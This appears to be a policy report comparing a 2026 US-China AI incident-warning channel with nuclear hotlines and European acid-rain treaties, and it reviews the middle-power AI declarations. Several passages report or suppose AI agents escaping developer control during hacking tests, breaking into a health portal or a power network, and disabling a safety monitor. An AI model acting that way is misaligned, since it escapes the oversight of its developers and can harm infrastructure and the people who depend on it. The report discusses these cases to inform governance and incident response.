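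There is evidence that governments respond to such incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After a 1987 outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, travellers faced stricter vaccination requirements, and countries became less likely to report cases. After 1996, when an international scheme began supplying vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, more countries reported them. Part of that increase may have been due to a rise in cases, since one of the worst meningitis epidemics on record occurred in 1996.

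The health regulations are meant to make reporting less damaging by requiring other countries to restrict trade and travel no more than necessary. Governments often ignored a similar rule in the earlier regulations, and many closed their borders in 2020 although WHO had advised against travel restrictions. A promise of help is easier to keep, because the countries that want the information can pay for the help themselves. But help is a weaker incentive to report for a government that is protecting a military secret.

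Confidentiality can reduce the fear of blame, as can a rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU applies such a rule to AI incidents, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that it encourages companies to share information quickly. The rule helps most when the person who knows about the problem might also be punished for it. A low, precise threshold for reporting would help too, because reports would then be routine and filing one would not imply that something terrible had happened.

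### An AI incident leaves nothing in the air

Writers on AI governance often look to these two agreements. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) refers to both, as does *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Contact points and common reporting forms would be easy to copy, and the United States and China have set up a channel for AI incidents, but independent detection is much harder.

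Radioactive material that crosses a border carries evidence of where it came from. Some AI incidents also leave traces abroad, but these are easier to miss, as in the Medicare portal incident, and provide less evidence of their source, as in the Hugging Face incident. Developers could make attribution easier by giving their agents identifiers that other organisations can check, though an agent that has escaped its developer's control might not use them.

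Other incidents have no visible effects outside the company. An agent may disable a safety monitor during an internal test, the company may discover that a model can design a dangerous pathogen, or thieves may copy a model's parameters. If the chance of discovery in the earlier example were only 5%, the expected loss from hiding the incident would be less than 1, and reporting would be the better choice only if the loss from it were close to zero. A foreign government would probably learn of such an incident only from the developer, its home government, an employee willing to speak, or an inspector with access to the company's records.

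## The United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each country is home to AI developers and exposed to risks from the other's, so each could gain from a rule that binds both. By early December they had published little beyond the agreement. The agreement does not require either government to make its developers more careful.

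### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

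The Trump administration began discussing a new channel shortly before the president's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (2026) describes this as a dramatic reversal, prompted by alarm at recent advances in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. In Beijing, the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue.

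Bessent proposed the warning system on 20 September, when he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Trump and Xi agreed to it in Washington a few days later and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments described these meetings differently:

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 20 September | The US proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security | The two sides discussed "AI-related issues" |
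| Washington, 23–25 September | Agreement on an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement on an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must be involved in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

*U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) gives the first American account, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

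"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump considers a more accurate name than artificial intelligence. According to the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), both leaders agreed to use the new term. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not mention this agreement in its list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and uses only "AI" there. The ministry later said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

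The difference in wording could cause problems if the two governments mean different technologies. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary model had caused it.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel in a speech on 10 November. Either country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release. His description does not clearly cover cases where an affected country has found an intruder and wants to ask whose it is.

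The Shenzhen meeting added a promise about military AI, at least in the American account. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Xi's remarks, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), are more general.

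### What remained open in December

Neither government has publicly said what counts as an AI incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether this includes a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and hackers outside government as possible shared concerns, but only as subjects for later talks on protocols.

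The threshold is also unclear. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November he spoke of "serious" ones. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal exposed no patient records and probably would not have counted as a potential threat to national security, though it might have counted as serious.

It is also unclear who would answer a call. Bessent and He Lifeng mainly handle trade and finance, and neither could be expected to monitor computer networks overnight. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Unlike the 1986 nuclear convention, the statements also do not list what a warning must include.

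Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body that would agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information routinely and review incidents afterwards. Company representatives would sit on its subgroups. They model it on a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss encounters at sea and in the air. The two sides met for those talks twice in 2026, in Hawaii and Shanghai, according to Global Times (2026). Regular meetings on AI would let officials test the procedures and get to know their counterparts before an emergency.

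Other countries are not part of the channel, and neither government has promised to pass warnings on to them. China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and wants the UN to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Middle powers have made separate commitments on alerts in a declaration known as the Paris Call.

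### Agents in a power company's network

Suppose an American lab is testing how well a new model can hack. Some of the lab's agents escape, as OpenAI's did in July, and one enters the computer network of a company that supplies electricity to a Chinese city. At 2 a.m., the company's staff notice that a stolen password is being used on a computer with access to substation controls.

Chinese officials might well suspect an attack. The American government has accused Chinese hackers of hiding in American power and water networks to prepare for a war, and China could expect the United States to do the same. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that governments could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. To rule that out, the two sides would need answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

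| | Question | Who can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Can the intruder switch off the power, and can staff lock it out? | The power company |
| 2 | Where do its commands come from? | The power company, then the cloud provider whose computers it uses |
| 3 | Did an American agency order this? | The US government |
| 4 | Whose agents are these, and are any still running? | The lab |
| 5 | What was their task, and what have they left in the network? | The lab |

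The first question, before any about blame, is whether the company can disconnect the controls, because that would give both governments time to think. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within an hour, so the Chinese authorities might know by 3 a.m. They could then send the United States the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses involved, though they would be wise to hold back a few details for later.

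An American official would first ask the military and the intelligence agencies whether they carried out the operation. China needs to hear the answer, but it cannot check a denial, and a government that had ordered an attack would also deny it.

The official would also have to trace the addresses to the cloud provider and then to the lab. Only the lab can match the intrusion to one of its tests, so it would need staff on call who could search its records and stop a test within minutes. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. Nothing published about the channel gives companies a role, which The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* identifies as a missing element.

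Once the lab has found its agents, the American government could tell China exactly when the lab will shut them down, and the power company could watch the activity stop. The lab's records should also contain the details that China held back. Both checks would show that the Americans had found the right agents, but not that the intrusion was an accident, because an attacker could also call off an attack and would have records of it.

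A complete list of the passwords the agents stole and the programs they left behind would be better evidence. The power company could use it to change the passwords and remove the programs, so a government that had ordered the attack would, by sharing the list, give up access it had worked to get.

Suppose Chinese officials initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely. They expect a government to hand over an accurate list nine times out of ten after an accident, but only one time in ten after an attack. If they receive the list and confirm its accuracy, their estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 50% to 10%. A bare denial would leave it at 50%, since they would expect a denial in either case.

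If the lab noticed the escape first, its government could warn China before the power company saw anything. Such an early warning would be more convincing, because a secret attacker has little reason to reveal itself. But the lab would have to tell its government within minutes or hours. California's usual 15-day reporting deadline would be far too slow, and it drops only to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life.

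The same questions would be harder to answer if someone used a private copy of a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American power company. The developer would have no records of how that copy was used, so China could truthfully deny involvement and still be unable to help.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, American staff took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The hotline carried written text because speaking through interpreters could have caused misunderstandings.

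The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were heading towards it. Soviet forces could detect the aircraft but not their purpose. An intrusion by an escaped AI agent creates a similar problem, but the government that has to explain it may not know what the agent is doing, as Johnson did with his aircraft.

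In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up permanently staffed centres, which came to exchange routine notices about missiles and inspections. This frequent use keeps the staff in practice. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the arrangement to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the American government used it to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The channel delivered the warning but could not make Russia act on it. Russia denied involvement, and stolen emails continued to appear.

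Lines between the United States and China have a worse record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

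The problem in 2023 came from how China handles hotline calls, not from the equipment. Chinese officials often cannot speak until the leadership has agreed on a position, and refusing a call is also a form of protest. Some Chinese analysts object to hotlines altogether, comparing them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed.

China considered itself the injured party in all three cases, and would do so again if American agents entered a Chinese power network. It might then refuse to talk just when the United States had useful information to share. The two countries' computer emergency teams could still share technical data, such as lists of stolen passwords, if they exchanged it automatically and did not treat each message as a political contact.

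Calls have sometimes worked. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that none was coming. China took that call, which came before anything had happened and required no apology.

### Warnings without safer laboratories

A warning lets another country limit the damage after something has gone wrong, but it does not require a developer to test its models in a more secure environment, and it barely changes the developer's costs. The duty to report might still help indirectly, because a government that has to warn a rival has a reason to make its own companies monitor their agents.

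Trump has shown little interest in going further. On the day his talks with Xi began in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). In November he was open to "reasonable" regulations, but not if they cost trillions of dollars. Bessent thinks the companies are responsible for their agents and "can slow down anytime they want to", as *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports. The Center for American Progress urged both governments to discuss the speed of AI development in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but they have announced no such talks.

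An earlier agreement between the two countries included a commitment about conduct. In 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions over Chinese hacking of American companies, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. They also planned a hotline on cybercrime. The security company FireEye counted far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups in 2016 than in 2013, though the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Outsiders could still count intrusions and compare them with the promise, whereas the 2026 agreement contains no promise about laboratories that anyone could check in this way.

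Chip controls make further commitments harder to reach. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the United States made talks easier to start by leaving these controls out of its September proposal. On 16 November, the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, and that China threatened countermeasures.

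Bessent's department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese officials therefore have to share information about dangerous models with a department that is also trying to limit China's computing power. They may fear that a detailed incident report would reveal which chips a company used and where it got them.

Accusations of copying create a similar difficulty. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese company that traced a safety problem to copied outputs could not explain the cause without supporting the American case. American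 companies would hesitate to share records that might help a rival copy their models.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the channel depends only on both sides recognising that they are vulnerable, not on trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline as enemies, which supports his argument. But distrust affects whether officials believe a message, so information the other side can check is more useful than an assurance.

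### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a more coercive approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they assume that rivals will not restrain themselves voluntarily.

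They argue that a country close to building a superintelligent system would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could either dominate them or lose control of the system and cause a disaster. The rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage of the training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this response, none would rush to build superintelligence. The three authors think rivals are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections.

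Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt that such threats would keep the peace. A government can see a missile launch, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight, so a rival might strike far too early or not realise that it should strike. Supporters reply that spies can learn a great deal about large projects, and that some uncertainty about what would provoke a strike also deters.

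Sabotage might also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI developer could keep copies of its model and spread its training over several sites. Bombing those sites would do more damage, but an attack on a nuclear-armed country could start the war the policy was meant to prevent. A home state that expected sabotage might also spend money on secrecy and stronger defences instead of safer testing. Most affected states could not threaten sabotage.

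The threat would also make an incident channel less useful. AI data centres depend on the electricity supply, so agents in a power company's network would look like the first stage of a sabotage campaign. If Chinese officials in the earlier example started out 80% sure that they were under attack, the same accurate list of passwords would lower their confidence only to about 31%.

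## Acid rain in Europe: from shared measurement to agreed cuts

Acid rain was killing the fish in Norway's and Sweden's lakes, and most of the acid came from coal and oil that other European countries burned. Norway and Sweden had little they could threaten those countries with. They began by measuring how much sulphur crossed each border. By 1994 most of the countries responsible had signed up to binding limits, and Britain, which had refused for years, was among them.

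### Scandinavian findings and foreign doubts

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and may fall in rain hundreds of kilometres away. Scandinavia's thin soils neutralise little of this acid. It washes aluminium out of the soil into lakes and rivers, where the aluminium poisons fish.

Menz and Seip credit a Norwegian scientist, Brøgger, with showing in 1881 that British pollution reached Norway. The subject became political only in October 1967, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote a newspaper article accusing Europe's nations of waging chemical warfare on one another. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), Odén had years of rain samples to work with because another Swede had set up a network of sampling stations in 1947 to find out how much the air fertilised crops.

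Within weeks Sweden took the matter to the OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries. Other delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve, although taller chimneys spread the gas further. They agreed to study the problem only after the Swedish delegate reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

In 1972 Sweden published a study forecasting that half the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years. The OECD study that followed was harder for other governments to dismiss as self-interested, because the 11 countries taking part included Britain and West Germany. Researchers listed each country's emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and modelled how the wind carried it, producing tables they called "blame matrices". The study concluded in 1977 that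 emissions from other countries measurably affected the air everywhere in Europe, though governments still argued about the amounts.

### A convention without numbers

In 1979, governments signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva, promising to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and gradually reduce it as far as possible. The convention contained no binding cuts. The Nordic countries had wanted them, but Britain and West Germany were among those that refused. According to a footnote, the convention also contained no rule on liability for damage.

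The convention did commit its members to a monitoring programme, EMEP, which had started two years earlier. Communist countries also took part in the programme, which had modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. When the two centres compared their calculations for three months of 1980, the results matched closely. In 1984 a protocol committed governments to paying for the programme, so its funding didn't depend on the countries with the most to complain about.

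EMEP took each country's reported emissions, used weather records to model where the sulphur would fall, and checked the results against measurements at ground stations. These measurements also gave some protection against false reporting. At one British station, scientists compared the measured sulphur with what the model predicted if emissions had stayed at their 1978 level. The difference broadly confirmed the drop in emissions that Britain had reported. However, *International Environment Threats through Transboundary Acidification* (Sprinz, 1990) notes that researchers adjusted some official figures because they suspected underreporting.

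Norway's entry for 1980 shows what the accounts could and could not settle. A British minister told parliament that Britain's emissions caused 9.8% of all the sulphur falling on Norway, or 17.4% of the sulphur whose origin was known, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of debates. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that EMEP could trace 56.3% of Norway's sulphur to a source. The last column assumes that sulphur falling on Norway declines in proportion to emissions:

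| Source of the sulphur falling on Norway | Share of total | Reduction in the total if this source cuts emissions by 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Other known sources, including Norway itself | 46.5% | 14.0% |
| Unknown | 43.7% | – |

An emissions cut by Britain alone would have helped Norway very little, but the same cut by every known source would have reduced the sulphur reaching Norway by about 17%. Norway therefore needed a general agreement, unlike the Americans at Trail, who had only one smelter to deal with.

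The unknown share left room for argument. Britain was responsible for about 17% of Norway's sulphur if the unknown share came from the same countries as the known share, in the same proportions, and about 10% if it came from natural sources or other continents.

The accounts also help explain why Britain was reluctant. Only 2% to 3% of its sulphur fell on Norway, and about as much on Sweden. Sprinz calculates that more than 80% of the traceable sulphur falling on Britain came from Britain itself, so it had little to gain from cuts elsewhere.

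### The 30% club

West Germany changed its position in the early 1980s, when it began to see itself as a victim of acid rain. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was damaging forest soils, and newspapers soon published many photographs of dying trees. Grennfelt and colleagues say the alarms were often exaggerated, and surveys could not establish that acid rain was the only cause of the damage. But West Germany began cutting its emissions almost immediately.

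A group of governments within the convention pledged to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. By May 1984 the group had 12 members. Hansard (1984) records that the five Nordic environment ministers urged Britain to make the same cut, and that the British government replied that it was "totally unjustified" to imply that Britain was the main cause of Nordic acid rain. The government also pointed out that British emissions had fallen by more than 30% since 1970. Most of that fall came before 1980, so it did not count towards the target.

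Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told parliament in May 1984 that the link between power stations and environmental damage was uncertain (Hansard, 1984). Days later her chief scientific adviser, Robin Nicholson, arranged a briefing for her and other ministers, which included a slide on barley yields headed "A little bit of sulphur does you good!" In his covering note, *Presentation on Acid Deposition* (Nicholson, 1984), he expected the ministers to conclude that scientists understood the damage to lakes fairly well but the damage to forests poorly.

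According to the briefing papers, scrubbers could remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a power station's waste gas. Fitting enough of them to cut national emissions by 30% would cost £600 million with a 1995 deadline, but £300 million with a 2000 deadline. The later deadline was probably cheaper because new nuclear stations would have replaced some coal by then. In July 1985 Britain offered a 30% cut by the end of the 1990s, according to Hansard (1985).

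That month 21 countries signed a protocol in Helsinki that made the pledge binding. Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States did not sign. The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1985) let a country cut either its total emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which could concentrate its cuts on plants near its western border.

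### Why Britain moved

On 11 September 1986 the British government announced that it would fit scrubbers to three large power stations (Hansard, 1986), a plan Thatcher also announced on a visit to Norway. Five months earlier, a minister had estimated that scrubbers at two stations, costing about £300 million, would be enough to guarantee the 30% cut by 1993 (Hansard, 1986). Britain was now promising more scrubbers than the pledge required, but the work would continue until 1997, and the government still did not sign the protocol.

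New evidence was one reason for the 1986 decision, in which the effects on Norwegian lakes and soils were a prominent consideration. The state electricity and coal boards had paid £5 million for a five-year study of Scandinavian lakes by the British, Norwegian and Swedish scientific academies. Its central question was whether cutting sulphur would bring the fish back, which British officials had doubted. Because the electricity board had helped pay for the research, it could not easily dismiss the results as foreign propaganda. In 1986 Thatcher wrote to the board's chairman about new evidence on acid rain, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Ministerial Private Office files*.

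Norway also kept raising acid rain with Thatcher herself. Its prime minister, Kåre Willoch, discussed it with her in November 1985, and she wrote to him about it early the next year. The announcement gave her something to offer his successor.

The government also had a domestic reason for the scrubber programme, which Hansard (1987) describes as a response to an expected rise in emissions. Emissions had been unusually low during the miners' strike of 1984 and 1985, but they rose from 3.56 million tonnes in 1985 to 3.74 million in 1986. The concession was also modest. Asked about Scandinavian lakes, a minister estimated that the three stations would reduce sulphur deposition by only 1% to 2% by 1997 (Hansard, 1986).

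Evidence and diplomacy probably secured this first step, but they explain less of the later cuts. In 1988 Britain accepted much larger cuts under a European Community directive on power stations and other large combustion plants. In the 1990s its newly privatised electricity companies replaced a lot of coal with gas because gas was cheaper. By 1993 British emissions were about a third below their 1980 level, which met the target Britain had refused to sign up to.

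### From equal cuts to what nature could bear

A flat 30% cut was easy to negotiate, but it took no account of where sulphur did most damage or where it was cheapest to remove. A tonne of sulphur does much less harm on chalk than on Norwegian granite. In 1988 the convention's members decided to base the next round on *critical loads*, the most pollution that each ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know.

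Each country mapped its own critical loads, using shared methods. A computer model called RAINS then combined the maps with EMEP's accounts and the cost of removing sulphur in each country. Given an environmental target, RAINS could find the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet it (Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk, 1991, *Science and Strategies in Europe*). IIASA, a research institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, developed the model, and governments could check the data it used.

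Much of Europe could not feasibly cut emissions to the critical load, so negotiators aimed to close about 60% of the gap. Suppose a forest receives 3 grams of sulphur per square metre each year and can tolerate 0.5. Closing 60% of that 2.5-gram gap would halve the sulphur to 1.5 grams, which is still three times what the forest can tolerate.

The *Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions*, signed in Oslo in 1994, set a different limit for each country. Sweden had to cut its emissions by 80% from the 1980 level by 2000, while Britain had to cut by 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010. Britain signed this time. Using critical loads to set the limits addressed its complaint that the 30% figure was arbitrary, and the later deadlines gave it time to replace old power stations.

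### Whether the treaties changed anything

European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80% from their peak, according to Grennfelt and colleagues. Every party to the 1985 protocol met its target of a 30% cut. That is weak evidence of the protocol's effect, because a government that already expects to cut emissions by that much can sign without changing its plans. France had more than halved its emissions by 1985, mainly by switching to nuclear power. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only after communism and much of the region's heavy industry collapsed around 1990.

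Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to account for countries choosing whether to join. They found that countries that ratified the 1985 protocol made significant cuts, but the protocol itself had "no discernible effect".

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reached the opposite conclusion. She compared each ratifying country with a weighted mix of other countries whose emissions had followed the same path before the treaty. After ten years, the ratifying countries emitted on average 22% less sulphur dioxide than the comparison group. She found similar effects for later protocols on nitrogen oxides (18%) and volatile organic compounds (20%), which help to form smog.

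Isaksen's method accounts better for countries whose emissions were already following different trends. But matching countries on their earlier emissions cannot fully account for later shocks, and during the ten years she studied, several ratifying countries in Eastern Europe lost much of their heavy industry. Some of the 22% may therefore be unrelated to the protocol.

Both studies could also miss an effect of the wider convention. Even before governments signed anything, measurement and repeated meetings may have changed what they wanted and influenced countries that never signed. Britain stayed out of the 1985 protocol, so such a comparison treats it as unaffected by the treaty. But it helped pay for EMEP, sent scientists and officials to the same meetings and had to defend its position there every year. The political scientist Marc Levy called this "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards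 that display pledges at fundraising events.

Grennfelt and colleagues also give much of the credit to the networks of scientists and officials that formed around the convention. Some of the Grennfelt group belonged to those networks, so they are not neutral judges. West Germany is a mixed example because it took part in the measurements for years but changed its policy only when it feared for its own forests. Britain changed its policy after research on Norwegian lakes, which is better evidence that shared science can persuade a country that suffers little itself.

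### Which of these conditions AI risk meets

A tonne of sulphur is chemically the same whoever emits it, and scientists could trace it from one country's chimneys to another country's lakes. AI risk has no such unit. Governments can measure the computing power used to train a model, but this is an input, like the amount of coal a country burns, and doesn't measure the harm to its neighbours. Joint evaluation of AI models could at least give governments a shared set of results, but nobody can yet state a critical load for AI, a level of capability below which no serious harm occurs.

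Governments knew how to reduce acid rain and what it would cost. In 1984 British officials could tell ministers that scrubbers on a large power station would cost £200 to £400 for each tonne of sulphur dioxide removed. AI developers have no comparable equipment for reducing the risk of losing control of a model, but some other precautions are almost as well understood as scrubbers were, such as isolating the computers on which developers test hacking agents. Governments could start with a simple common pledge on these precautions, as the 30% club did on sulphur emissions.

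AI comes closest to meeting the third condition, that the emitters were also victims. Sprinz estimates that about half of the traceable sulphur fell on the country that emitted it. In the earlier example of a $30 billion precaution, a home state that bore half the expected harm, instead of a fifth, would have acted without outside pressure. The United States and China would both suffer in an AI catastrophe, but their governments have to believe in the danger before this affects their decisions, whereas West Germany could already see its trees dying.

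Sulphur negotiators also had two advantages that AI negotiators may lack. Scrubbers made electricity more expensive, but no government feared that fitting them would give a rival a military lead. And the negotiators had time, because the damage built up over decades and cuts could still do some good after a long delay. The first binding cuts came 18 years after Odén's article.

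## Middle powers call for control of frontier AI

In the autumn of 2026, middle powers tried to start something for AI similar to the 30% club on sulphur, which began as a pledge by governments that wanted others to join them. On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and an international institution. On 9 November, a smaller group of governments signed a second declaration in Paris with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States and China did not sign either text, and neither text sets a numerical target or a penalty.

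### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the first initiative. Støre says that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and its 22 signatories. They refer to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems, and they make three demands:

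- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

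The first demand addresses companies, but only a government can make testing mandatory. Any signatory could require it for models sold in its own country, and Australia announced a plan for such a law seven weeks later. Testing before deployment would not have prevented the incidents that prompted the call, because the agents escaped during tests.

The third demand is the most ambitious and the vaguest. Støre compared the proposed institution to the nuclear agency IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements that each state accepts, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency on the same terms would have the least access in the United States and China, the countries it would most need to inspect. Hindustan Times'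 *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call also leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call, but the American government did not. President Trump told the UN the next day that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against new structures of global governance a day later.

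Some critics thought the leaders had asked for the wrong thing. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said that governments were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and existing laws against hacking. He wants prison for executives and fines in the billions for companies. His argument is strongest for the EU, which has a law to enforce, while Kenya or Moldova would find it much harder to prosecute an American executive.

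### Who signed in Paris

French President Emmanuel Macron had not signed the September call. On 9 November he hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them on video, which produced the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments as signatories. The table compares them with the countries that had signed the September call when it was launched:

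| Signed | Governments |
| --- | --- |
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
| Paris Call only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
| Neither | The United States, China, India, South Korea and others |

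The Paris list is uncertain because the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day before the Dutch version, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These three countries may have signed later, since the declaration stayed open to new endorsements, or the Dutch list may include governments that only took part in the meeting.

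Nine companies appear on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's list adds Sakana AI of Japan and four civil society organisations. Neither list includes a Chinese developer. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion without signing.

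### What the signatories promised

Unlike the September call, the Paris Call contains promises by the signatories themselves. None is legally binding, and the wording varies a great deal in strength:

| Subject | Firmer wording | Weaker wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | All signatories are "committed to" a common framework and "agree to publish" findings that are not sensitive | A shared public collection "could" include testing methods and results |
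| Outside testing | | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
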